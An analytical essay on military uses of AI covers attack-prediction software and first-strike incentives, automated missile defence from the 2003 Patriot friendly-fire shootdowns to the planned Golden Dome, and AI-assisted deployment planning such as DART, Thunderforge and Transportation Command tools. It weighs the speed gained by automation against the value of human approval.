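The New Republic worries that confident predictions will tempt leaders to use that capability. Its main example is Rhombus, a company with a $200 million US Air Force contract whose software reportedly made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78%) were accurate. The figure means little unless we know what the predictions were about, since the man who predicted no change in any country scored 98%.

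The temptation to strike first would remain even if predictions became more accurate, and it could grow. Suppose a leader faces 100 crises and thinks there is a 30% chance in each that the adversary will fire. He believes a mistaken strike would do five times as much harm as a justified one would prevent, so he will strike only if the chance of attack is above 5/6, or about 83%. Without further information, he never strikes. Now suppose software accurately sorts the crises into those with a 90% chance of attack and those with a 5% chance. For the average to remain 30%, about 29 crises must be in the first group and 71 in the second. He strikes in all 29, including about three in which the adversary was not going to attack.

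The same software reassured him in the other 71 crises, which supports VanHerck's side. Rhombus says it did something similar during a flare-up between India and Pakistan, when it found that activity at Pakistani bases only looked like nuclear preparations. This is the company's account of its own product, but a leader who would otherwise have acted on fear benefits from a well-founded estimate of 5%.

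In 2021, a reporter asked VanHerck whether an analyst already worried about an adversary might find her fears confirmed in a flood of data. He answered that the effect was "exactly the opposite". He said a government that learns of a threat late can only react and may feel forced to escalate, while one that learns early can pick up the phone or position forces as a deterrent. He added that people would still make all the decisions.

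The last point does not help much, because in the example a person orders all 29 strikes. The option of telephoning the adversary is a much better argument. The software's 90% is the chance of an attack if nobody intervenes, but a leader deciding whether to strike needs to know the chance that remains after he has tried something milder. If a call would dissuade half of the adversaries who were going to attack, 90% becomes 45%, well below his threshold. Striking first makes sense only if he thinks the adversary has already decided to attack and cannot be dissuaded, and car parks and fuel trucks provide very little evidence of that.

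But a call may show an adversary that the Americans have found his launchers. He can then move them, and the chance to destroy them may be gone. A leader with days of warning can call, wait and look again, while one with only hours may feel that he has to choose between calling and striking. VanHerck's argument therefore depends on having days of warning, which his experiments did not publicly demonstrate.

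It also depends on the adversary being open to persuasion. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States had months of warning, far more than the three days VanHerck had imagined. It published intelligence, sent the director of the CIA to Moscow and briefed its allies, but Russia still invaded. The warning did help Ukraine and its allies prepare. The United States did not strike first, which was to be expected because Russia is a nuclear power whose forces it could not have disarmed. The New Republic points to the 2026 bombing of Iran, where excellent intelligence made the opening attack attractive. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so neither case shows what a leader would do if he believed he could destroy a small nuclear arsenal in time.

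A country with such an arsenal cannot wait for the question to be settled. General John Shanahan, a former head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that widespread use of AI to track other states' nuclear forces would be especially destabilising. If North Korea, say, thought that American software could find its launchers and predict their use, it would have good reason to scatter them at the first sign of tension or to let local commanders fire them. The software would flag the scattering as a change in routine, and the Americans would have to decide whether North Korea was afraid or preparing to attack.

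## Automated missile defence, from Patriot to Golden Dome

Once a missile is in flight, the defender knows an attack is under way but may have less than a minute to shoot it down. People often cannot act that quickly, so missile defence has become the main field in which armed forces let machines fire weapons. The American Patriot system, which protects troops and bases with interceptor missiles, can launch them without a person approving each shot. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were protecting, but also shot down two allied aircraft. Golden Dome, a planned missile defence system for the whole United States, would automate the same work on a far larger scale and put some interceptors in orbit.

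### From radar echo to launch

An air-defence system works through six steps:

1. A radar detects an object by its echo.
2. The computer joins successive echoes into a track, which gives the object's position, speed and direction.
3. It classifies the track by comparing it with stored rules. A steep, fast descent suggests a ballistic missile, for example. The battery can also send a radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, a system called identification friend or foe (IFF).
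4. It ranks the threats by where they are heading and how soon they will arrive.
5. It assigns each target an interceptor that can reach it in time.
6. The battery fires, and the radar follows the target to see whether it needs a second shot.

Patriot has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode. In semi-automatic mode, the computer does everything up to firing, then waits for a person to approve the shot, so there is a human in the loop. In automatic mode, the computer also fires, and the crew can only stop it. In both modes, the computer has already classified the object before the crew have to act, and they see that classification as a symbol on a screen. If the symbol is wrong, an operator who approves the shot may make the same mistake as a computer that fires by itself.

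### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew nearby was watching for ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the computer's rules for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the crew's screen showed one coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, got no answer and fired in self-defence, at a range of 25 kilometres according to a US Central Command report cited by FlightGlobal. The missile killed the pilot and navigator.

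The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which criticised the Patriot crew's rules of engagement but found that the crew had followed them. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and the inquiry thought they should have been limited to the known threat from Iraq.

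The aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The ground crew had tested it before take-off, but there was no firm evidence that it answered any challenges during the mission. The Patriot battery could send encrypted challenges, but nobody had loaded its codes for the simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft were using. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although a power failure might have disabled both modes.

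The crew's IFF check was also weaker evidence than it must have seemed. The computer already used the lack of a reply as one reason to classify a track as hostile. A second unanswered challenge therefore added little evidence, because the same fault would explain both missing replies.

Other units could have supplied independent evidence, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and had no access to the wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was isolated, but a person still launched the missile.

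The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it, but waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real. Their training also discouraged them from using the time to check. The Army trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and the training focused more on generic threats than on Iraq's weapons or recognising false alarms.

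The threshold rule from the first section suggests that the crew should have fired only if the alarm was more likely to be true than false, because the harm from a mistaken shot (F) and the harm from a missed missile (L) were roughly equal. A mistaken shot would kill two airmen, and a real missile might kill a similar number of soldiers and destroy a radar. Very few such alarms would have been true in a war where Iraq was firing few or no anti-radiation missiles. Nobody can work this out in a minute with a missile apparently approaching, so the people who wrote the classification rules should have done it beforehand.

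### Nine missiles and two aircraft

On 2 April, two Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18C returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). In a third incident, the pilot of an American fighter mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and attacked it. The battery had been mistakenly tracking the fighter, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*.

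The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined all three incidents. Its full report is classified. The public summary shows that Patriot had misidentified White's aircraft as a ballistic missile, but does not include the reason or whether a person approved the shot.

The board still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Other sensors confirmed eight of the nine intercepts and the ninth was probable, and no Iraqi missile caused damage or deaths. The Arms Control Association credits two of the nine to the PAC-3, then the newest interceptor. The Iraqi missiles were easier to hit because they were fairly slow and, unlike the Scuds of the 1991 Gulf War, did not break up in flight. But their short range made them harder to stop, as did the coalition's wish to hit them at high altitude in case they carried chemical weapons.

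Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of fighting, over 4,000 for each Iraqi missile Patriot engaged. Patriot shot down an allied aircraft only about once in 20,000 sorties, but allied aircraft made up two of the eleven targets described in the board's summary. The board estimated that, with some 60 batteries covering the same airspace, there could have been millions of chances to misidentify an allied aircraft.

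The board found that Patriot's operating procedure was "largely automatic" and that the Army trained operators to trust the software. It thought this design suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to a war with few missiles and thousands of friendly aircraft. It called for operators to have more control.

That conclusion is fair, but human approval would not have been enough, since the people who fired on the Tornado were following their training. The board also wanted new displays and software, better links between air-defence systems and safe corridors for returning aircraft. It was most exasperated by the encrypted form of IFF, which had performed badly in many exercises and had not been fixed. Without reliable identification and an outside view of the airspace, an operator has little basis for correcting the computer's classification, and laboratory studies of automation bias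 suggest that people will often accept it.

Hesitation can also kill people. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) describes a January 2024 attack on Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan. An enemy drone arrived just as a friendly one was returning. Nobody fired an interceptor, and the enemy drone killed three soldiers and wounded more than 40.

### What Golden Dome would add

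In January 2025, President Trump ordered a shield against missiles from any adversary, now called Golden Dome for America. *Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein, Director of Golden Dome for America* (2026) describes it as a "system of systems" and estimates its cost at $185 billion through 2035. It would connect weapons the United States already has, including Patriot, and add new sensors and interceptors in space.

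The interceptors would form layers, so that a missile that got past one might meet another. For a long-range ballistic missile, the layers correspond roughly to three phases of flight:

| Phase | Approximate length | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Boost, while the rocket motor burns | 3 to 5 minutes | Interceptors in orbit (planned) |
| Midcourse, coasting through space | 20 minutes | Ground-based interceptors, mainly in Alaska, and interceptors in orbit (planned) |
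| Terminal, as the warhead re-enters the atmosphere | A minute or so | THAAD, a longer-range relative of Patriot; Patriot itself against shorter-range missiles |

The first stage, due in 2028, is much more modest than the full plan. El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028* reports that on 17 September 2026 Guetlein described it as a defence against a "decapitation" strike (a surprise attack to kill or isolate the country's leaders) or an attack by a "rogue nation". The second stage, due in 2035, relies on technology that is not yet ready. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* suggests that the 2028 version could be little more than the existing interceptors in Alaska, Patriot and THAAD batteries, and extra protection for Washington and STRATCOM.

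Connecting the batteries could correct one of the faults of 2003. Lieutenant General John Rafferty, who commands the Army's space and missile defence forces, describes the aim as "any sensor, best shooter". A battery would no longer depend on its own radar, and a crew facing an unexpected symbol could see what everyone else was seeing. But if software merges all the sensor data into one picture, a false track could reach every launcher in the country, much as NORAD's test data reached several command posts at once in 1979.

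### The first three minutes

Missile defenders want to hit a missile during its boost phase, while its motor is still burning, because it has not yet released its warheads and decoys and its flame is easy to see from space. This phase also leaves the least time to approve an interception. An interceptor has to reach the missile before the motor stops, and at any moment most interceptors in orbit are over the wrong part of the Earth.

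Suppose a missile's motor burns for 180 seconds and satellites need the first 60 to detect and track it. In the remaining 120 seconds, an interceptor that averages 6 kilometres a second can reach a target up to 720 kilometres away. If a person takes 30 seconds to approve the shot, the reach falls to 540 kilometres. Area depends on the square of distance, so the area each interceptor can cover shrinks by about 44%, and the defence would need almost 80% more interceptors to cover the same total area.

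The lack of time for human approval is therefore partly a matter of money. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system that meets Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. According to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, more than 60% of that would pay for 7,800 interceptors in orbit, which could engage only ten targets at once. Adding enough interceptors to allow 30 seconds for approval could cost hundreds of billions of dollars more.

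A large attack makes human approval harder still. Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support Golden Dome, expect hundreds of launches, each within reach of several interceptors, and see "no time for a human decision on each shot". *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says* (Sherman, 2025) reports the same view from Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon research official. Major General Mark Piper of NORAD goes further and wants a network that can respond in milliseconds, according to La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*. Such speed would add little in the example, because an interceptor launched a whole second earlier would reach only 6 kilometres farther. Removing the 30 seconds of human approval would save much more time.

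### Who turns the dial

Guetlein's answer is to let commanders set the level of automation anywhere "from none to fully automated", according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* (2026). In August 2026 he said AI would combine the sensor data, choose the best weapon for each threat, direct the shot and assess the damage.

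On 14 September he said they might set control to "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and automate more as the threat accelerated. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* (2026) reported that month that senior military leaders more broadly see a key role for AI in the system's command and control.

An adjustable setting is a sensible response to the Defense Science Board's criticism, since a procedure designed for a mass attack had been used in a sky full of friendly aircraft. But a surprise attack begins in peacetime, when people would have to approve each shot Guetlein's system takes. The 2028 version could perhaps manage this, because interceptors in Alaska have several minutes to act. Interceptors in orbit would not have that long, so commanders would have to either leave them on automatic every day or accept that they might miss the first missiles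 of a surprise attack.

Gopalaswamy and Dant ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, and what happens if an adversary learns what changes the setting. An adversary might fake a mass attack to make the system fire, or keep an attack small enough that the system keeps waiting for approval. They want the government to write the rules in advance and rehearse them, and they cite Israel's Home Front Command, where a radar detection can trigger a public warning within seconds without human approval. That is a useful precedent for writing rules, though a false siren does much less harm than a mistaken intercept.

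These rules do not seem to exist yet. Gopalaswamy and Dant found contracts for interceptors, satellites and launches, but none for the rules that would connect a sensor to a weapon. Since February, planners had been working on how to operate the system, and they were still meeting in October, according to Military Times' *US Army support for Golden Dome missile shield takes shape* (2026). The deputy commander of the task force preparing for the system said there was "a lot we still have to figure out".

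Some contractors expect AI to leave few people in control of firing. Wald, of the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, told Defense One (2025) that AI could move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop" and cut a firing team from a dozen to "two men in a can". If those two people had 120 seconds to divide 200 rising missiles between them, they would have 1.2 seconds for each one. They could stop the whole system if something looked badly wrong, but they could not supervise individual shots.

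### Five seconds, preferably two

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for software to interpret missile and space threats. Military Times reports that the software must produce results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. It would combine radar, satellite images, live video and classified reports, and help distinguish objects flying close together, which is difficult with existing tools.

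The request specifies 20 to 30 megabytes of data a minute, about the rate of streaming one film, with bursts of up to five gigabytes. That volume is usually modest, and the difficulty is in interpreting the data.

The software would produce alerts with a confidence score. An analyst could approve each resulting action, a person could supervise, or the alert could go straight to other machines. A government could therefore move from using the software for decision support to delegating decisions to it without buying anything new.

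The preference for two seconds matters most for automated use. If an analyst needs 30 seconds to judge an alert, receiving it three seconds sooner shortens the total time by less than a tenth. But if the alert goes directly to a weapon, those three seconds could be most of the delay between detection and firing. The Pentagon might want fresh data for other reasons, since a fast missile travels some 20 kilometres in three seconds and a stale display could also mislead an analyst.

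The request requires bidders to demonstrate significant improvements in both speed and accuracy over existing systems, which is more than VanHerck's experiments demonstrated publicly. The test conditions will matter as much as the score. Patriot's classification rules, for example, would probably have done well in a test where most objects were missiles, but their faults appeared when almost everything in the sky was friendly.

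### Whether defensive fire is safer to delegate

The case for letting software decide when to fire defensively is strong when the target is a ballistic missile. An interceptor destroys a weapon rather than a city, and diplomacy can do little once a missile is in flight. If a mistaken shot only wastes an interceptor, and a warhead that gets through could kill 100,000 people, then firing is justified even when the probability of a real attack is very low. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons exempted some supervised defensive systems from the senior review it required for other autonomous weapons.

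If a fault creates a single track where there is no object, a mistaken shot does little harm because it wastes only one interceptor. But a false mass attack like the one on NORAD's screens in November 1979 could make an automatic defence fire most of its interceptors within minutes, leaving the country open to a real attack. Officers took almost six minutes to dismiss that alarm, and by then an automatic defence would already have launched any interceptors meant to hit missiles during boost. Requiring two working sensors of different kinds to confirm each target would have prevented those launches, but the second sensor may need more time than a boost-phase defence has.

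The harm can be much greater if the computer misclassifies a real object. A rocket carrying a satellite looks a lot like a long-range missile during its first minutes. Hundreds of these rockets are launched each year, while there have so far been no nuclear missile attacks. Governments usually announce space launches, and in peacetime a person would have time to check. In a war, though, Russia might urgently launch replacements for damaged satellites just when American commanders had given the defence system more autonomy. If the system shot down one of these rockets, Russia could think the United States was trying to blind it before a nuclear strike.

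A missile defence system can alarm a rival even if it never misfires. The Congressional Research Service's *Golden Dome* (2025) notes that members of Congress have argued since the 1950s about whether such systems destabilise deterrence. It distinguishes crisis stability, in which neither side has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first, from arms race stability, in which neither has an incentive to build more of them.

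A small defence can weaken both. Suppose a rival has 200 missiles and the American shield can stop ten. If the rival fires them all, 190 get through, so the shield hardly matters. But if the United States strikes first and destroys 95% of them, only ten remain, and the shield might stop them all. A rival that worries a president might do this in some future crisis could build more missiles or prepare to launch on warning, even if it doesn't believe Washington is planning such a strike.

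Guetlein told senators in April 2026 that Golden Dome would "expand decision space". It could do that for an American president facing an attack of a few missiles. If the shield was likely to stop them, he would lose less by waiting, and automating the interception would give him more time to think about retaliation. The benefit is much smaller against Russia or China, because the Congressional Budget Office doubts that even the $1.2 trillion system could stop a major attack by either, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*.

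The sensors are more likely than the interceptors to add time for a response. Sean Gainey, a retired general who previously held Rafferty's command, told MeriTalk that early warning from space would give military personnel more time to respond, and that the technology would be useful whether or not the whole shield was built. Better tracking may still worry a rival that relies on hiding its launchers, but tracking alone carries no risk of shooting something down by mistake.

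A rival can also reduce the time available for interception by changing its missiles. If it shortened the motor's burn from 180 seconds to 150, the interceptor in the earlier example would have 90 seconds instead of 120. A 30-second approval would then take a third of that time, and the pressure to remove the approval step would grow.

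## AI in planning and moving troops

An armoured brigade takes weeks to reach another continent. Its tanks go by rail to a port, cross an ocean by ship and meet the soldiers who flew ahead. Armed forces have planned such moves with computers for decades, and since 2025 the Pentagon has been adding language models that draft the plans. A troop movement rarely needs approval within seconds, so the argument for removing people from the decision is much weaker than in missile defence. But the slow pace also gives an adversary weeks to watch the movement and respond.

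### What DART computed

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the US Army selected nearly 300,000 troops and more than a million tons of equipment and supplies to send to Saudi Arabia within six months. In *Army Experiences with Deployment Planning in Operation Desert Shield*, Stucker and Kameny (1993) found that planners had no early warning, no plan ready to use and at first little idea of how many troops they would need. They were still writing the schedule when the first units left.

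The schedule for a military deployment is a large database. Each record describes a unit or a load of cargo, the ports it will pass through and the dates it must move. A medium-sized plan has about 7,000 records and a large one about 40,000. *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description* (Berliner, Thacker and McCormack, 1992) reports that, on older systems, creating or changing the database often took longer than the crisis it was meant for.

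DART came out of a research programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its developers turned it into a working tool in the autumn of 1990, and planners at US Transportation Command and European Command used it that winter. It tested whether the available ships and aircraft could deliver a plan's units on time:

1. A planner loaded the schedule and corrected obvious errors.
2. The planner entered the ships and aircraft available, the ports, and whether the Suez and Panama canals were open.
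3. A simulation applied that transport to the schedule and estimated when each load would arrive.
4. The planner looked for late arrivals, changed the plan and ran the simulation again.

In a simplified example, ten ships that each carry 15,000 tons and take 30 days for a round trip deliver an average of 5,000 tons a day, so moving 200,000 tons takes 40 days. If the Suez Canal closes and the round trip grows to 45 days, the same cargo takes 60 days. If the canal is open but the destination port can unload only 4,000 tons a day, the cargo takes 50 days, and adding ships would not shorten that.

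Berliner and his co-authors, who worked for the companies that built DART, say it cut the time between running a simulation and acting on the result from days to minutes. Planners could use the time saved to compare more alternatives. People still decided which forces to send, and in December 1992 DART still could not write a full schedule from a list of major units.

DART also arrived too late for the first deployments, which ran from August to October. Stucker and Kameny credit the speed of the whole operation to computerised information and modern procedures, but also to the intelligence and determination of the staff, who had to work around overloaded systems.

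### Thunderforge and the 36% claim

In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit hired Scale AI to build Thunderforge for Indo-Pacific Command and European Command, the headquarters that plan for war with China and Russia. According to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming*, the Pentagon wanted the software to summarise large amounts of information, draft plans and orders, run automated wargames, and compare the advantages and risks of each course of action.

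Thunderforge combines language models from Microsoft and Scale AI with Lattice, a data-sharing system made by the defence company Anduril (Breaking Defense, 2025). Scale AI's *Introducing Thunderforge* (2025) says Anduril is connecting the language models to its modelling and simulation software. The Defense Innovation Unit describes AI agents that simulate scenarios and "refine proposed courses of action" (Washington Times, 2025).

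An agent is a language model that can operate other software. Given a commander's goal and a list of available forces, it could write several plans and simulate each one. If one plan left a brigade without fuel on the sixth day, the agent could add a supply convoy or send a smaller force, then run the simulation again. It could also compare the effects of assigning the brigade to different parts of a region, one form of the "theater-wide resource allocation" that officials want Thunderforge to support.

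The simulation is an important check because a language model can write a convincing plan that the available trucks cannot carry out. But the simulation is more reliable about trucks than about enemies, because engineers can measure a truck's fuel consumption, while someone has to guess how an adversary will react to the convoy. If the simulated adversary never mistakes a deployment for preparation to attack, the software will tend to favour sending more troops sooner, because it counts the military benefit and leaves out the main political risk.

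Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a download page for a company eBook, advertises a 36% cut in planning time. *Media Monitor* (2026), a Newsroom America summary of a Breaking Defense item about the eBook, attributes the figure to "a leading defense research organization", which supposedly found that planning teams finished mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, with equal or better quality.

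Neither page names the organisation that ran the test. Scale AI's *Scale for National Security & Homeland Defense* repeats the number, also without naming the tester. The claim therefore rests on the vendor's account, though the comparison with control groups suggests somebody ran a real experiment.

The advertisement also overstates the result. Mission analysis is the early stage of planning in which staff work out what the task requires, what forces they have and what limits apply. If this stage takes a quarter of planning time, cutting it by 36% shortens planning by only 9%.

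In its 2025 announcement, Scale AI promised agents "always under human oversight", but its product page refers to "keeping humans on the loop", a weaker form of control. More than a year after the Pentagon hired the company to build Thunderforge, *Agentic Warfare* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026), written for Scale AI, stated that "AI is unreliable without humans" and that the Pentagon still had to define how authority and responsibility work in teams of people and machines.

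### Six thousand answers in an hour

The Air Force ran a series of three planning experiments in 2025 called DASH. Collins (2026) reports in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* that two companies' systems produced over 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in an hour. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, said the machines made recommendations 16 times faster than people and produced 30 times as many. That implies people produced about 200 solutions, or ten per problem, compared with about 300 per problem from the machines.

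In one test, American, Canadian and British military personnel competed against the software on hypothetical combat problems:

| | People | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Viable and tactically valid plans | 48% | 97% |
| Plans that failed | 52% | 3% |
| Time to produce recommendations | 19 minutes on average | 90% faster, or about 2 minutes if this means a tenth of the time |

This is strong evidence that software can do some planning tasks better than trained people under time pressure. Collins does not say how many people took part or who judged the plans, so it is hard to know whether 48% is typical of a good staff. Ohlund said nobody saw the software hallucinate (invent false information), but 3% of its plans failed, so a plan can be bad even if all its facts are true.

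The tasks also differed from moving an army. In one experiment, the software had to match weapons to targets, which can involve finding an aircraft, a second aircraft to support it and a data link between them. A program can check much of this against known ranges and equipment, but it has much less information for predicting whether Poland will admit another brigade or whether Russia will respond by deploying one of its own.

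A person reviewing 6,000 solutions in an hour would have only 0.6 seconds for each, so the software ranked them according to the situation and the commander's intent. A commander who reads only the top three of 300 relies on the software's ranking to rule out the other 297. That may be a good use of time, but the commander should know how the software ranks solutions, including whether it accounts for the risk of provoking the enemy.

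Ohlund's team designed the experiments with information overload in mind. In *Air Force AI Shortens Targeting & Attack* (Osborn, 2026), Ohlund describes looking for the point at which people can absorb no more data and machines have to take over. Software that produces hundreds of options brings people closer to that point, unless it also discards most of them.

### Transportation Command in the Iran war

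After the United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Transportation Command had to keep troops and cargo moving while Iran obstructed shipping near the Strait of Hormuz and fired on American bases. DefenseScoop's *Transcom turns to AI-enabled logistics, data-driven planning as Middle East disruptions intensify* (2026) reports that the command rerouted aircraft through other airfields and stored fuel in more places. Its commander, General Randall Reed, said information technology and "smart" systems had helped develop options and decisions faster.

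Data scientists working beside the operators in US Transportation Command's (Transcom) operations centre built about 33 tools in two weeks. Operators brought problems to the data scientists, who had 24 hours to produce a first working version. Vincent (2026) interviewed Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*.

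The tools are built on the Maven Smart System. Maven began in 2017 as a project to find objects in drone footage, and now combines satellite images, radar, ship and flight tracks, and intelligence reports in one interface. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), Maven can generate options for attacking an observed threat, and officers can question the system in ordinary language. More than 100,000 personnel use it, according to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026).

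One of the new tools read State Department cables and picked out those that affected transport, such as one reporting that a country had refused to allow military flights. Another took about 15 seconds to summarise the previous day's movements for Reed, including how many were late. Samuelson said a team of four or five people used to spend hours preparing the same summary.

Software that summarizes supply reports supports commanders' decisions by giving them information sooner. A general who learns about a late shipment at seven in the morning instead of noon has five more hours to respond. The main danger is that the software omits a delay and nobody notices, because the people who used to compile the summary no longer see the raw reports. They could estimate how often this happens by checking a few randomly chosen days by hand, which would take little work.

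The Vanguard USA points out that all the figures come from one official and that nobody has independently confirmed them. The same official says about half of the tools are still in use, which is a good rate for prototypes built in a day. Results elsewhere have been uneven. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* that early results in some cases had fallen short of the hype.

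Supply work may be among the best uses of military AI because it is repetitive and people can check the results. *Beyond Targeting*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examines ammunition resupply and the daily scheduling of air operations. It concludes that suitable software could make both faster and more flexible with fewer staff. This is a forecast from two case studies, but the Army could test it by checking whether trucks arrive with the right shells.

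### Agent Network and Chinese command theory

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy made Agent Network a priority project, covering the use of AI agents from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. The network launched in June and is still a decision-support tool whose agents recommend courses of action.

If the agents that draft a plan share a network with the agents that help carry it out, approving the plan could automatically trigger the next steps. That would depend on the agents' permissions, which would be very hard for outsiders, including adversaries, to see.

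Chinese military writers have similar ambitions for what they call "intelligentised" warfare. Official commentators have complained for years that some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. Machine-assisted command appeals to Chinese theorists partly because it might make up for these weaknesses. Some predict a battlefield "singularity", when combat becomes so fast that people have to leave most decisions to machines.

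Other Chinese writers want people to keep making the important decisions, and the Communist Party has reason to agree because it insists on absolute control of the army. Theoretical writing is also weak evidence of what Chinese headquarters use. But American planners who read about the singularity may conclude that they need to move faster, and Chinese planners can draw the same conclusion from Agent Network.

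### One brigade from alert to arrival

Suppose the president is considering sending an armoured brigade from Texas to Poland during a crisis with Russia. The table simplifies the American procedure. Its third column lists steps that software could start if permitted, though it is not known to start any of them today.

| Stage | What software proposes | What it could trigger | Who must sign |
|---|---|---|---|
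| Warning | An alert about unusual Russian activity | A message telling headquarters to start planning | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| Choice of plan | Courses of action with simulated results | A request for troops | President or defense secretary |
| Alert | A brigade that is ready to go | Recall of soldiers from leave; packing of equipment | Defense secretary |
| Schedule | Cargo lists, ports and dates | Transfer of the records to the transport system | Regional commander, who confirms the requirement |
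| Departure | Trains, ships and flights | Bookings and fuel deliveries | Defense secretary, for the deployment; Transportation Command, for the transport |
| Transit | Another port or airfield if one closes | Diversion of a ship or aircraft | Transportation Command; the host government must also admit the troops |
| Arrival | Matching of soldiers with equipment; routes inland | Movement towards the border | Regional commander; combat needs a separate order from the president or defense secretary |

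The defense secretary's deployment order is the clearest commitment, but Russia may notice the brigade preparing before he signs it, because soldiers disappear from the town around the base and railway wagons collect beside the base. If a government requires a person to sign the deployment order but lets software recall soldiers and book trains in preparation, the software's actions could therefore still warn Russia.

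Faster planning can give leaders more time to decide. Suppose a brigade must be in Poland on day 40 and the journey takes 25 days. If planning takes five days, the president has to decide by day 10. If software cuts planning to one day, he can wait until day 14 and use the extra four days to negotiate.

He can also use the four days to get the brigade there earlier. Russian planners cannot tell which he will do, so they may assume the worse case and start moving their own troops sooner.

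### How a movement looks from the other side

Troops sent to deter an attack look much like troops sent to start one, because both need ammunition, fuel and hospitals near the border. The KGB's RYAN catalogue listed troop readiness under cover of exercises as a sign of war, and software of the kind VanHerck wanted would flag a full railway yard whatever the reason it was full.

Deliberate deception makes the problem worse because it gives other governments more reason to suspect later American movements that are routine. American bombers and supply movements can mislead an adversary about where an attack will come from, which helps the attacking force. Transportation Command officials told DefenseScoop that Operation Midnight Hammer, the June 2025 strike on Iranian nuclear sites, had underscored the value of deceptive logistics.

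Reed wants AI to make supply routes less predictable, according to DefenseScoop's *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries* (2026). This makes sense in a war, when an enemy who can predict a convoy's route can ambush it. In peacetime, though, predictable movements reassure adversaries. An adversary can ignore ships that arrive on their usual day, such as the first Monday of the month, but if dates and ports are random, its analysts have no normal pattern to help them recognise a real mobilisation and may react to harmless changes.

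If software could issue alerts without approval, such reactions could build on each other quickly. Suppose each side's software responds to an alert by putting 20% more units on alert than the other side has. If one side starts with 10 units, the next totals are about 12, 14, 17 and 21, doubling after four responses. If leaders approve one response a day, this takes four days, which gives them time to call each other. Software that issues the alerts itself could reach the same total before anyone had arranged a call.

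Neither program in this example is malfunctioning. Each follows a rule that its own government might consider cautious, and a person who saw only one response would probably approve it. The leaders' main advantage is that over four days they can notice the pattern and ask what the other side wants. (Whether language models tend to recommend escalation is a separate matter, which researchers have tested in simulated crises.)

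Physical movement slows the process and is hard to undo. A planner could reverse changes to DART's database, but a ship carrying a brigade's equipment that is ten days into its crossing needs about ten more to return, and the equipment is unavailable for any other crisis during that time. Turning the ship around can also look like weakness to an ally or a trick to an adversary. Leaders who know this will hesitate to cancel a movement even when the reason for it has disappeared.

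Software can reasonably be allowed to reroute a ship around a closed port, but a person should decide whether to send the ship. A mistaken deployment could start the crisis it was meant to prevent, whereas a mistaken detour wastes fuel and a few days. Having a person approve the deployment adds perhaps an hour to a journey of several weeks.

### Wrong numbers and quick signatures

Most failures will probably begin with mundane errors in data or commands rather than with a decision to go to war. In 1990 the deployment databases lacked safeguards. Stucker and Kameny's list of problems includes misunderstandings about how to verify movement requirements and difficulty correcting movement information. DART made errors easier to find, but it also let a planner change large numbers of records with a single command, so one mistake could send hundreds of units to the wrong port. Berliner and colleagues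 recognised that easier access to the data might create a need for greater accuracy.

Shared platforms can spread an error much further. The Vanguard USA reports that data feeds built at Transportation Command now appear on the dashboard of Central Command's commander, and that some tools fill gaps in data on fuel and aircraft condition. If the dashboard shows these estimates like measured figures, a planner may count on fuel that nobody has confirmed is there, and aircraft sent to use it could be stranded.

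Two headquarters that read the same data feed will agree even when the feed is wrong, as American command posts did in the false alarm of 1979. If the dashboard shows which airfield supplied a fuel figure and when, a transport planner who doubts the figure can call the airfield to check how much is in the tanks.

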